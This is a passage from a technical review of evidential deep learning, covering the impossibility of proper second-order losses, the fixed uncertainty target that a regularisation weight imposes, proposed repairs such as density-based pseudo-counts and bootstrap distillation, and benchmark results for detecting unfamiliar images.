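For ordinary probabilities, some losses reward honesty. A loss is *proper* if people can minimise their expected loss by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected loss. Squared error is strictly proper. Someone who believes that the chance of heads is 0.7 expects a loss of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, but 0.25 from reporting either 0.5 or 0.9.

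Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, ask whether any loss could do the same for a whole distribution over probabilities. Such a loss compares the reported distribution with a label. The expected loss is an average over two random draws, first a list of class probabilities from the person's actual belief and then a label from that list.

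A strictly proper loss of this kind can't exist, because the chance of each label in the two-stage draw is its mean probability under the belief. Someone with the belief Beta(1, 1) and someone with the belief Beta(500, 500) both expect heads half the time, so any report has the same expected loss for both. The best report for one is therefore also best for the other, and no loss can make each of them strictly prefer to report their own belief.

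The 2023 theorem claims more, namely that the loss can't even be proper in the weaker sense, if it meets one of two sets of assumptions:

1. The loss changes almost continuously with the report, and it is lower exactly when the report gives the observed label a higher mean probability.
2. In at least one case, a report has a lower loss although it gives the observed label a lower mean probability. This happens with penalties that favour flat distributions. A further condition restricts the losses for the other labels, and Bengs and colleagues interpret it as treating all mistakes alike.

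The critics acknowledge that these cases don't cover every possible loss. The first case is also too strong. With two classes, the squared error of the projected probability meets that case's assumptions and is proper, because an honest report minimises it. It isn't strictly proper, since every distribution with the right mean does equally well. The theorem should therefore claim only that no strictly proper loss exists, which is enough for their argument.

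Shen and colleagues point out that the result is also limited to losses that compare a distribution with a label. If researchers can construct a sensible target distribution, for example from the predictions of many networks, they can compare the network's distribution with it directly, as distillation does.

### What the right spread would be

If there is no true Dirichlet distribution for an image, critics need another standard for judging the network's output. Bengs and colleagues (2022) propose two minimal requirements. First, the expected uncertainty should never rise as the training set grows, and it should fall at some point. Second, with unlimited data, the distribution should shrink to a single point at the true class probabilities. These requirements do not specify how wide the distribution should be after, say, 100 examples.

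Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose a standard that does fix the width. It is the distribution of predictions an ordinary network would make for a given input if it were retrained many times, each time on a fresh training set of the same size. They call this the *reference distribution*. For a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads, the ordinary prediction is the share of heads observed in N tosses, and its standard deviation is √(0.21/N), which is 0.145 for ten tosses and 0.0145 for 1,000.

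They don't regard the reference distribution as the one true answer, because it depends on the network, the loss and the training algorithm. Computing it also requires unlimited fresh data, so they can use it only in simulations. More seriously, it can be far too narrow. A coin with two heads lands heads in every fresh sample of three tosses, so the ordinary prediction is always 1 and the reference distribution has no spread. An opinion based on the same three tosses has u = 0.4, which seems more sensible. Similarly, a network too simple for its task can make the same mistake on every fresh sample.

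A defender of evidential networks can therefore reasonably reject the reference distribution as the only standard. The two requirements from 2022 are harder to reject because they follow from the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty.

### Losses without a penalty

An evidential loss has to average over the network's Dirichlet distribution. It can average the class probabilities and then compute the loss, which puts the expectation inside the loss. Or it can compute the loss for each possible list of class probabilities and then average the results, which puts the expectation outside.

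When the expectation is inside the loss, as in Re-EDL, the loss depends only on the projected probabilities. If the first class is correct, the log loss is 0.470 for the parameters (5, 2, 1), (10, 4, 2) and (50, 20, 10), but their uncertainty masses are 0.375, 0.19 and 0.04. Jürgens and colleagues prove that many Dirichlet distributions always fit equally well in this way, so the data can't determine which of them the network outputs.

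With the expectation outside, the optimum is a point mass, which claims complete certainty. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 70% of its tosses and the network outputs a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.7. By the earlier split into error and variance, the average squared-error loss is

0.42 + 0.42/(S + 1)

The loss is 0.452 for S = 12 and 0.424 for S = 102, and it approaches 0.42 as S grows. These figures are the same whether there were ten tosses or 10,000. Bengs and colleagues prove the general result for coin tosses and any convex loss, including squared error and cross-entropy. Jürgens and colleagues extend it to networks flexible enough to output a separate distribution for every input.

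### What the penalty does

Researchers add a penalty for departing from the flat distribution partly to prevent this. Jürgens and colleagues show that minimising a loss with such a penalty is equivalent to minimising the loss alone while capping the total penalty over all training examples. They call this cap an "uncertainty budget". The weight λ sets the cap, so the network can't become arbitrarily certain, but the total depends on the researcher's choice of λ and not on how much the network could have learned.

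Shen and colleagues calculate exactly what the network should output under such a penalty. For the expected cross-entropy, the derivation takes only a few steps. Let Q be the distribution that the network outputs for some kind of input, and let ηₖ be the true probability of class k for that input. Averaged over the labels that such inputs receive, the loss is

E_Q[−Σ ηₖ · ln pₖ] + λ · KL(Q ‖ flat)

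The flat density is constant, so the divergence equals E_Q[ln Q(p)] plus a constant. Dividing everything by λ doesn't change which Q is best, and gives

E_Q[ln Q(p) − ln(p₁^(η₁/λ) ⋯ p_K^(η_K/λ))] + constant

The product in the second logarithm is, up to a constant factor, the density of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + ηₖ/λ. The whole expression is therefore the divergence between Q and that distribution, plus a constant. It is smallest when the two are identical, so the network's target is

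αₖ = 1 + ηₖ/λ

S = K + 1/λ

u = K / (K + 1/λ)

If the prior isn't flat, its parameters replace the 1s. The result applies to prior networks trained with the reverse divergence, belief matching, and both kinds of posterior network.

With ten classes and λ = 0.01, S is 110 and u is 10/110, or 0.09, for every familiar input, whether it is clear or ambiguous. The formula doesn't include the size of the training set. If a flexible network memorises its training labels, ηₖ is 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere, and S is still 110.

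The coin example shows what is missing. In the table, 70% of the tosses landed heads, the Bayesian starts from the flat prior, and the evidential learner uses λ = 0.01.

| Tosses | Bayesian: u | Bayesian: standard deviation | Evidential: u | Evidential: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.045 |

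The two agree only at 100 tosses, because λ = 0.01 makes the learner behave as if it had seen 1/λ = 100 tosses. It is overconfident with fewer tosses and underconfident with more. Setting λ to 1/N would reproduce the Bayesian answer exactly. Bengs and colleagues consider letting λ fall as the sample grows, but object that the researcher would then control the uncertainty from outside. A single λ is also a problem for a network, because it gives the same target u to a common breed of dog with perhaps thousands of similar training images and a rare breed with only five.

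With the small values of the weight λ that researchers often prefer, evidential networks are more likely to be overconfident than too cautious. At λ = 0.0001 and with ten classes, the target u is 0.001, whether the network has 50 training images or 50,000. Critics often describe the failure as uncertainty that never vanishes, which suggests that the networks are too cautious.

The setting of λ also affects the measured aleatoric uncertainty, which should be a fixed property of the data. Researchers usually measure it as the average entropy of the class probabilities under the Dirichlet distribution. For two equally likely classes, the true value is ln 2, or 0.693. The target distribution gives 0.688 with λ = 0.01 but 0.553 with λ = 1. Shen and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the measured value changes with λ.

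They also trained evidential networks on samples of increasing size and measured mutual information on held-out test data. The networks became more accurate as the samples grew, but their average mutual information stayed almost constant and never approached zero. This happened with both real and artificial two-dimensional data. The theorem describes only an ideal optimum that a trained network may not reach, so the experiment adds evidence that the problem also arises in practice.

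### A simulation with a known answer

Jürgens and colleagues compared evidential networks with the reference distribution on a problem with two classes and a single feature x. The true probability of the first class was 0.5 + 0.4·sin(2πx). They drew training inputs only from 0 to 0.5, where this probability lies between 0.5 and 0.9, but tested the networks on inputs from 0 to 1. The training sets had 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. To estimate the reference distribution, they drew 100 fresh training sets of each size and trained an ordinary small network on each. The evidential networks had the same hidden layers but output the two parameters of a Beta distribution.

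With the expectation outside the loss and no penalty, the evidential network's 95% intervals were extremely narrow, as the theory predicts. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed much from the reference, particularly on the half of the range without training data. Shen and colleagues' formula applies to this loss and gives a target of Beta(91, 11) at x = 0.25, where the true probability is 0.9. This target has a standard deviation of 0.031 at all three sample sizes, whereas the reference distribution for an estimate based on counts would become about three times narrower between 100 and 1,000 examples.

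They also measured the distance between the learned and reference distributions for six values of λ from 0 to 0.5. The distance was relatively large both where there was training data and where there was none, and changing λ made little difference.

In a second experiment, they trained networks 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, with different random starting weights and for up to 15,000 epochs. With the expectation outside the loss and no penalty, the Beta parameters were still growing when training ended. The penalty slowed this growth considerably. With the expectation inside the loss, the parameters varied widely between runs despite the identical data. A penalty reduced this variation too, but it can't provide the missing information about which width is right.

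The simulation is small, and it tests whether the width of the distribution is right, not whether the network ranks inputs correctly. The accompanying theorem about penalties shows only that, for any source of data, the learned distribution differs from the reference for some λ and some input. It does not rule out that a better λ could bring the two close together for most inputs. Shen and colleagues' formula gives a stronger reason to doubt that the learned uncertainty is epistemic, because any fixed λ gives the same u to all familiar inputs, regardless of how much relevant data each has.

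### Evidential regression

The same problem occurs in *evidential regression*, which predicts a quantity instead of a class. The best-known version, which Amini and colleagues published in 2020, assumes the quantity is normally distributed and outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, that describe a distribution over its mean and variance. The loss puts the expectation inside the logarithm, so the fit to the data depends only on γ, α and β(1+ν)/(να). With α = 2, the outputs ν = 1, β = 1 and ν = 100, β = 1.98 fit the data equally well. But the epistemic uncertainty about the mean, β/((α−1)ν), is 1 for the first and 0.02 for the second. The method adds a penalty on confident errors, but Bengs and colleagues argue that the resulting loss can still favour a more uncertain report over an honest one. Jürgens and colleagues tested regression on a cubic curve with random noise. The evidential networks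 predicted the mean about as well as the reference model, but did not reproduce its epistemic uncertainty.

### How far the argument reaches

Some of the early criticism contained mistakes. The 2022 paper argues that a large λ keeps the distribution from shrinking to the truth, and that a very small λ makes the learner completely certain from the start. Shen and colleagues found that the proofs of both claims treat the differential entropy of a point mass as zero, when it is minus infinity. Any positive λ therefore gives a point mass an infinite penalty and rules it out. This makes the claim about small λ false, but the claim about large λ holds for every fixed λ above zero, so the correction strengthens the main conclusion.

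The simulation in the 2022 paper doesn't support that conclusion either. Bengs and colleagues simulated between 10 and 100,000 coin tosses and searched for the distribution with the lowest penalised squared error. They measured its spread as an entropy over 1,000 bins, for which a flat distribution has 9.97 bits. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the entropy fell from 6.53 bits after 100 tosses to 4.87 after 1,000 and 1.58 after 100,000. If the penalty had been counted once per toss, as in the loss they criticise, the entropy should hardly have changed. Counting it once for the whole dataset reproduces their values for 100 and 1,000 tosses. Ordinary Bayesian updating also counts the prior only once, and the uncertainty then shrinks with more data, as it should.

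Shen and colleagues' theorem, as proved, also doesn't cover the original evidential loss of 2018. They write that loss with a penalty on the whole distribution, but the original penalty first removes the evidence for the correct class. The table gives the results of minimising the original loss directly for two classes and λ = 1 (the full weight of the penalty in the original method). It compares them with the target derived above.

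| Share of labels for the first / second class | u, cross-entropy with full penalty | u, original 2018 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0.67 | approaches 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.67 | 0.89 |

When all the labels agree, nothing limits the evidence for the correct class, so u falls as long as training continues. When the labels disagree, evidence for either class is misleading for some of the examples, and the penalty keeps total evidence low. The original loss avoids the fixed target, but its optimum still doesn't depend on the number of training examples. Its u reflects how often the labels disagree, which is aleatoric uncertainty. A familiar image that is equally likely to be either class would get a u of 0.89, close to the value an unfamiliar image should get.

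The theorem also doesn't cover Fisher weighting, because the weights depend on the network's output. Shen and colleagues expect it to have some other arbitrary target, though they don't derive one. The theorem does cover posterior networks, but their densities restrict which outputs they can produce. With the tiny λ that Charpentier and colleagues use, the network may remain far from its target. The pseudo-counts in posterior networks also explicitly include the number of training examples, so the optimum alone doesn't determine how these networks behave.

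The most important limit is that the target applies only to inputs of the kind that appear in training, because the loss contains no others unless the researcher adds outliers. On unfamiliar inputs, the network's output depends on how it generalises, and the theorem doesn't determine whether u will rise. An evidential network could therefore give nearly the same u to all familiar images and a higher u to unfamiliar ones. Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only a correct ranking, and they suggest that this may explain the good results others have reported. Shen and colleagues likewise regard these networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. On either view, a high u can be a useful warning, but its size doesn't measure how much the network has yet to learn.

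## Replies and repairs

Defenders of evidential networks differ in how much of this criticism they accept. Some keep u (the uncertainty mass) but make weaker claims about what it measures. Others redesign the loss function, tie evidence to the density of the training data, or go back to training several models.

### When a ranking is enough

The least ambitious defence is that u can still serve as a warning score even though it doesn't measure missing knowledge. If a radiologist has time to recheck 5% of a hospital's scans, the hospital only needs to know which scans have the highest u. Similarly, for a system that rejects unfamiliar inputs above a threshold, only the ranking matters once the threshold is set. The theorems about the size of u therefore don't matter here. For both uses, u needs to rank inputs better than scores that take equally little compute, such as the entropy of a softmax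 network.

Even this modest use has limits. Evidence can keep growing during training, as in Sensoy's demonstration, so an engineer has to reset the threshold after every retraining. Some rankings also require more than separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. For example, someone deciding which images to label next wants to find the classes with few examples, but can't identify them from u when u has a fixed target.

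Fusion depends on the actual value of u, not just on how u ranks the inputs. In the earlier example, sources A and B had a fused projected probability of 0.59. If B is a network whose training inflated its evidence tenfold, to 10 observations for and 40 against, the fused probability drops to 0.31. This reverses the conclusion, even though the network still ranks its own inputs in the same order. Deciding whether more training data is worth collecting also requires a u that changes with the amount of data.

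### Rebuilding the objective

*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats evidential training as Bayesian updating in which each label counts as τ = 1/λ observations. It sorts existing methods by three choices: the prior weight W, the evidence strength τ, and the training objective. In these terms, R-EDL changes W, the original method's growing penalty lowers τ to 1, and Pandey and Yu's added term amounts to a larger τ for correctly classified images.

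Their own version, GEDL, penalises the whole distribution. It sets W with Jøsang's shrinking formula but replaces the limit of 2 with a constant, which is 0.5 in the experiments. At each point in training, τ is 100 divided by the sum of the average Dirichlet strengths so far, and is never less than 1.

None of these settings includes the number of training images. With ten classes, this W keeps the strength S above 2.3, so the sum passes 100 within 43 steps and τ equals 1 from then on. The ideal output for a clear image then has the evidence of a single observation, giving u = 0.58 and a projected probability of only 0.48. The trained network can't have been near this optimum, because Liu and colleagues report 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a calibration error below 0.05. Either training stopped far from the optimum or the code differs from the printed schedule.

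Liu and colleagues concede that evidential methods don't reduce epistemic uncertainty to zero, even with unlimited data. They propose that u measures distributional uncertainty instead, in the sense that Malinin and Gales gave the term. For large S, the mutual information of a Dirichlet distribution is approximately

MI ≈ (K − 1) / (2S)

and is therefore proportional to W/S for a given W. The approximation is good even for modest evidence: for Beta(8, 8) it gives 0.031, and the exact value is 0.030. On photographs with increasing amounts of snow, noise and other damage, u rose together with mutual information and the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, while the disagreement within an ensemble followed a different trend.

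That agreement is weak evidence, because all three measures come from the same Dirichlet output and depend mainly on S. They would agree just as well if the network had the wrong S for every photograph. The new label is more accurate than "epistemic", but using it means dropping the claim that the critics attacked. None of the experiments varies the size of the training set.

GEDL detected unfamiliar images well in some tests. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, its area under the precision-recall curve was 92.6%, compared with 85.0% for R-EDL, but the standard deviation over five runs was 6 points. On images from CIFAR-100, GEDL scored lower than R-EDL (85.4% against 87.7%).

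Tang and colleagues also start from variational inference, but they treat the label as a measurement of the class probabilities with normally distributed error. The resulting loss is the expected squared error from 2018 plus a penalty, weighted by β, on the whole distribution. Because this penalty also applies to evidence for the correct class, it addresses their objection that the original loss rewards such evidence without limit.

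They also replace the last layer. The new layer stores one learned *prototype* per class, a typical direction in feature space, and computes the evidence from the angle between the input's features and the prototype:

eₖ = softplus(γ · (cos(features, prototypeₖ) − m))

The cosine can't exceed 1, so abnormally large feature values don't give a photograph more evidence. With γ = 20 and m = 0.3, no class could have more than 14 units of evidence. But γ and m are learned, so the researcher doesn't know the limit in advance.

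Their theorem bounds how far the loss on new data can exceed the loss on the training data, and this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n training examples. It does not bound u, and it can hardly show that u goes to zero, because the proof assumes that u never falls below some minimum. The bound also grows with 1/(minimum u) − 1, which is 9 for a minimum of 0.1 and 99 for 0.01.

Tang and colleagues also take the bound to prove that adding exactly 1 to each class's evidence is optimal. But the gap grows with the total weight of the prior, so 1 gives the smallest gap only because they don't allow prior parameters below 1. The prior with the lowest upper bound also may not have the lowest error.

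When there are two classes and all the labels agree, the method's loss is lowest at a u of about 0.53 for β = 0.5 and about 0.20 for β = 0.1, whether there are ten examples or ten million. So the method, like GEDL, leaves the fixed target in place.

It does seem to detect unfamiliar images better. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC averaged 0.897 over three sets of such images, against 0.883 for Re-EDL, the next best method. (The paper prints averages of 0.913 and 0.896, which don't match its own rows.) When Tang and colleagues removed both the penalty and the new layer, accuracy fell to 67% and the AUROC on house numbers to 0.33. That is much worse than the original evidential method did in the same paper, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much the two changes contribute.

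### Tying evidence to density

A more direct repair makes evidence depend on how much training data lies near the input. Density-aware evidential deep learning, which Yoon and Kim proposed in 2024, does this after training. It fits Gaussian densities to the network's features and uses the density at a new input to adjust the output.

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, object that such methods add density as an afterthought. They first derive the fixed target for u again, by a variational argument of their own, and then ask what should replace it. Uncertainty should be higher where training inputs are sparse, and epistemic uncertainty should vanish as the sample grows. In a small neighbourhood of an input x, the expected number of training examples of class k is roughly proportional to n · P(x) · P(k | x), so they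 use this product as the evidence:

αₖ = 1 + n · P(x) · P(k | x)

u = K / (K + n · P(x))

The natural posterior network splits the pseudo-counts in the same way, but it trains the density and the classifier together and multiplies by a constant that the researcher tunes. Carlotti and colleagues train them separately and multiply by the actual number of examples. Their method works with any classifier, including a random forest, and doesn't need an evidential loss, so it keeps only the form of the output from evidential deep learning.

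This repair does make u fall as the training set grows. In the earlier example with two bell-shaped classes and 1,000 training images, u was 0.009 for an input near class A and 0.974 for an input far from both classes. With 10,000 images, the values would be 0.0009 and 0.79. With a million, even the far input would have a u of 0.04, which is appropriate because the training set would contain dozens of examples like it. Carlotti and colleagues prove that the distribution concentrates on the true class probabilities if both the density estimate and the classifier converge to the truth.

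But the formula, like the posterior network, depends on the scale of the input. If the input is a length, measuring it in centimetres instead of metres divides the density, and so the evidence, by 100. The choice of units therefore implicitly determines how close two inputs must be to count as neighbours.

The experiments suggest that the resulting counts are far too high. When Carlotti and colleagues left out the factor n on CIFAR-10, the Brier score (the squared error of the class probabilities) on familiar photographs rose from 0.10 to 0.77. A score of 0.77 corresponds to a density of about 0.8, assuming a flat prior, a confident classifier and roughly the same density for every photograph. Multiplying that density by the 50,000 training images gives each photograph around 40,000 units of evidence. The method thus treats most of the training set, regardless of class, as close neighbours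 of every photograph.

This doesn't harm the ranking. Removing either n or the classifier's predictions left the AUROC unchanged, at 0.90 for images from CIFAR-100 and 0.97 for house numbers, but removing the density lowered it to 0.50. Detection here therefore depends entirely on how well the density is estimated. Carlotti and colleagues criticise posterior networks for estimating it on learned features, but they do the same for CIFAR-10.

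Their method did about as well as a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, better on house numbers (0.966 against 0.963) and worse on CIFAR-100 (0.900 against 0.907), and it needs only one pass. On a harder task, telling the spectra of stars from those of galaxies and quasars, the ensemble did clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.68. The original evidential method scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

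### Distilling models trained on different samples

Shen and colleagues accept the criticism, having made much of it themselves, and conclude that the missing ingredient is model uncertainty. A single trained network gives no indication of how different its predictions would have been with other training data. Their remedy, *bootstrap distillation*, finds out by training several:

1. Draw several random samples from the training set.
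2. Train an ordinary classifier on each sample.
3. Record the class probabilities that each classifier gives for every training image.
4. Train one Dirichlet network to put high density on the recorded probabilities.

The last step is the same as in ensemble distribution distillation, but the classifiers were trained on different data, so their disagreement reflects how much a prediction depends on which examples happened to be collected. Their predictions give the Dirichlet network several lists of class probabilities for the same image, which the labels alone can't provide.

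The coin example shows why the uncertainty falls. In the table, 70% of the tosses landed heads. Each sample's "classifier" is its share of heads, and a Beta distribution has the same mean and variance as these shares.

| Tosses | Bayesian u | u from samples of half the tosses | u from samples of a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |

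With samples of half the data, the result is almost exactly the Bayesian one, although nobody specified a λ. Smaller samples exaggerate the uncertainty, about ninefold here, so the researcher's choice of sample size still affects u. But in every column, u falls in proportion to the number of tosses, which no fixed λ would allow.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. The distilled network's uncertainty fell as the training set grew, and the network also did better on practical tasks. As with other distilled ensembles, the final network needs only one pass, but training takes more computation.

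The method also shares the weakness of the reference distribution, which has zero width for a coin that has landed heads on every toss. It can therefore be badly overconfident about a rare class whose few examples all look alike, when a warning is most needed.

### Possibility instead of probability

Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, blame probability theory itself. A probability distribution must allocate all its mass even when nothing is known. For example, the flat Beta(1, 1) gives only a 10% probability that a coin's chance of heads is below 0.1, which is a definite claim. *Possibility theory* requires only that the most plausible value have possibility 1, so it can represent complete ignorance by giving every value a possibility of 1, which rules nothing out.

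In their theory, the possibility of a set of network weights depends on how well the weights fit the training data compared with the best available weights. The possibility of a prediction is that of the best-fitting weights that produce it. For a coin with seven heads in ten tosses, a chance of 0.5 has the possibility

0.5¹⁰ / (0.7⁷ × 0.3³) = 0.44

With 70 heads in 100 tosses, it would be 0.0003, so the theory can represent the effect of more data.

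Searching through all possible weights is infeasible for a large network, so Ni and colleagues assume that the network can change its prediction for one training image without fitting the others any worse. The possibility of a prediction for that image then depends only on the image's own label, and equals the probability that the prediction gives to the labelled class. A prediction of 0.5 therefore has a possibility of 0.5 whether there are 50 similar images or 50,000. Belief matching has the same problem.

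The assumption may well be accurate, and Ni and colleagues report tests that support it. If it is, the problem is deeper, because a network flexible enough to give any answer on one training image could presumably also give any answer on a new image while still fitting the training set. By their definition, every prediction for the new image would then be fully possible, so the ideal output for anything outside the training set would be total ignorance. The trained network's actual output there depends on how it generalises, as with the older losses.

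The loss used by Ni and colleagues penalises the network only when it assigns a prediction more plausibility than the reference does, so it does not penalise excessive certainty about the recorded label. With two classes, the mismatch falls from 0.091 to 0.010 as the parameters go from (11, 1) to (101, 1). Ni and colleagues recognise that the output could become arbitrarily sharp and add a penalty, weighted by λ, on the parameters of the wrong classes. Like the original penalty, it does not limit the evidence for the correct class.

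The method, called DAPPr, is simple and performs well. Trained on CIFAR-10, it reached 92.0% accuracy and an area under the precision-recall curve of 91.7% for detecting house numbers. F-EDL, a recent evidential method that uses a more flexible distribution than the Dirichlet, reached 91.2% on both measures. When the methods were trained on CIFAR-100, F-EDL was the better detector, by about two points on house numbers. These results suggest that the loss works in practice, but they don't test the claim that possibility theory gives u a firmer meaning.

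### Epistemic calibration

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a new test rather than a new network. A classifier is calibrated in the ordinary sense if, for example, 70% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are positive. *Epistemic calibration* applies this to the whole second-order distribution, requiring that among all inputs that receive the same distribution, the share of positives equal that distribution's mean.

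Hoarau's test is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a network outputs Beta(7, 3) for 500 inputs and Beta(70, 30) for another 500. Both distributions have a mean of 0.7. If 60% of the first group and 80% of the second are positive, the overall share of positives is 70% and the network looks calibrated. It still fails the test, because the width of the distribution gives information about the label that the mean should already include. Hoarau also defines an error measure that estimates how far a model is from passing, and reports substantial differences between methods with similar predictive performance.

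Hoarau presents the criterion as a check on the reported uncertainty itself. He proves that a model passes exactly when the variance of each reported distribution equals the average squared distance between values drawn from it and the true share of positives. That sounds like a test of width. But this average is always the variance plus the squared difference between the true share and the mean:

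average squared distance = variance + (true share − mean)²

The variance appears on both sides of the requirement and cancels, so only the mean has to be right. If half the inputs are positive, a network that outputs Beta(1, 1) for every input passes, and so does one that always outputs Beta(500, 500), even though their uncertainty masses are 1 and 0.002 respectively.

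## How well Dirichlet networks detect unfamiliar inputs and their own errors

People want a Dirichlet network to flag unfamiliar inputs, flag its own mistakes, abstain when a mistake is likely, and give class probabilities that match observed frequencies. The first task depends on the total evidence, which should be lower for unfamiliar inputs, making u higher. The other three depend mainly on the projected probabilities. A network can therefore do well at one task and fail at another.

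### Detecting unfamiliar images

Shen and colleagues compared eight existing methods with their own method, bootstrap distillation, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. For each dataset, they assembled four sets of 10,000 unfamiliar images: house numbers, greyscale pictures of clothing, small photographs from TinyImageNet, and the familiar test images altered by blurring, pixel shuffling and contrast changes. All the methods used the same base network, and each result is an average over five training runs.

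The table gives AUROCs. Those for detecting unfamiliar images use mutual information as the score and are averaged over the four sets. Those for detecting misclassified test images use the highest projected probability. Dropout distillation trains a Dirichlet network on the outputs of 100 runs of a single network with dropout.

| Method | Unfamiliar, CIFAR-10 | Unfamiliar, CIFAR-100 | Errors, CIFAR-10 | Errors, CIFAR-100 |
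|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Belief matching | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Posterior network | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Natural posterior network | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Original evidential method | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Fisher weighting | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Ensemble distribution distillation | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Dropout distillation | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

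Most methods detected unfamiliar images well on CIFAR-10 and rather poorly on CIFAR-100. Bootstrap distillation, which requires training 100 classifiers first, averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on CIFAR-10, barely more than belief matching. Its advantage was clearer on CIFAR-100, where using differential entropy instead of mutual information to measure uncertainty raised its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.81.

Neither training on outliers nor estimating densities brought a clear advantage. Belief matching, which does neither, did at least as well as the prior network and both posterior networks. In the CIFAR-100 test, the prior network's AUROC on TinyImageNet photographs was only 0.62, compared with 0.71 for belief matching, even though the prior network's training outliers came from TinyImageNet.

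This looks more like a failure of training than a failure to generalise to new kinds of outliers. Shen and colleagues found that prior networks detected unfamiliar images better without *batch normalisation*, a common component that rescales a layer's values using averages over the current batch of training images. They think batch normalisation explains why other teams got much worse results from prior networks than Malinin and Gales reported. Outlier training may therefore work better than it appears to in the table, but only with a suitable architecture.

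Some of the test images were also easy to recognise as unfamiliar, because house numbers and greyscale clothing differ from colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ways that have little to do with the objects shown. On CIFAR-10, the original evidential method had an AUROC of 0.99 for the altered test images and 0.86 for TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it had 0.74 for TinyImageNet but 0.51, close to chance, for the altered images, a failure that an average over the four sets can hide.

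The comparison is also weak because its networks classified only 54% to 65% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, whereas the softmax network in Pandey and Yu's experiments reached 76%. It included no ordinary softmax network or ensemble, so it can't show that a Dirichlet output is better than the usual alternatives. The original evidential method did worse than ensembles in the experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Carlotti and colleagues.

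Another alternative measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Chen and colleagues describe two such methods, DUQ and SNGP, as nearly competitive with deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Like an evidential network, both need only one forward pass, but they require extensive changes to training.

In their December 2025 evaluation, Pandey and colleagues also test classification on TinyImageNet. They acknowledge that many evidential variants are sensitive to architecture and settings, so good detection on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of good detection on harder tasks.

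### Why density estimates fail

Density estimates and outlier training help on simple data. Shen and colleagues trained networks on three clusters of points in a plane. Belief matching couldn't distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them, but the prior network and both posterior networks could. This advantage disappeared with photographs.

One reason is that the amount of data needed to estimate a density grows very quickly with the number of features. The posterior network reduced each CIFAR-10 image to six features. Dividing each feature into ten intervals gives a million cells, but there were only 40,000 training images. The 12 features used for CIFAR-100 give a trillion cells. A normalising flow needs less data because it fits a smooth density, but its errors still multiply across features. If the estimate were 10% too high for each feature independently, the combined estimate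 would be 1.8 times the true density with six features and 3.1 times with 12.

An unfamiliar input can also have a higher density than a familiar one. In a bell-shaped density with d independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical training example lies about √d from the centre. The density at the centre is exp(d/2) times the density at such an example. This factor is 2.7 with two features but about 3,000 with 16, the number of features in the natural posterior network. An unfamiliar image that the encoder places near the centre would therefore get far more evidence than a typical familiar one.

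This could help explain that network's AUROC of 0.20 on CIFAR-10. A value so far below chance means mutual information was usually higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Since mutual information depends mainly on the Dirichlet strength S, the density estimates were probably higher for the unfamiliar images.

Reducing the number of features doesn't solve the problem, because the encoder may then discard whatever distinguishes unfamiliar images. Shen and colleagues trained a posterior network with only two features so that they could plot them. The density model gave high uncertainty to empty regions, as intended, but the encoder had placed the unfamiliar images in the same region as the familiar ones, a failure known as *feature collapse*.

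### Total evidence as an energy score

A detector can work even if its score has no statistical meaning. Shen and colleagues explain the success of evidential networks by comparing them with *energy-based* detectors, which use the raw scores zₖ of an ordinary classifier. The *free energy* of an input, a term borrowed from physics, is

E = −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

It is low when at least one score is high. The detector flags inputs with high energy. Researchers can also train the classifier to make this difference larger, by adding a penalty to the usual cross-entropy:

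−ln p_c + τ · max(0, E − m_in)² for a familiar input

τ · max(0, m_out − E)² for an outlier

The first penalty pushes the energy of familiar inputs below m_in, and the second pushes the energy of outliers above m_out. The weight τ determines how much the penalties count. A Dirichlet network has a counterpart for each quantity:

| Energy-based detector | Dirichlet network |
|---|---|
| exp(zₖ) | αₖ |
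| Class probability, exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ) | Projected probability, αₖ/S |
| Free energy, −ln Σ exp(zⱼ) | −ln S |
| Target for familiar inputs, m_in | −ln(1/λ) |
| Target for unfamiliar inputs, m_out | −ln K |

With ten classes and λ = 0.01, the two targets are −4.6 and −2.3. For a prior network, which sets αₖ = exp(zₖ), the two scores are the same quantity in different notation, since S = exp(−E) and so u = K · exp(E). For an evidential network with the exponential activation,

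u = K / (K + exp(−E))

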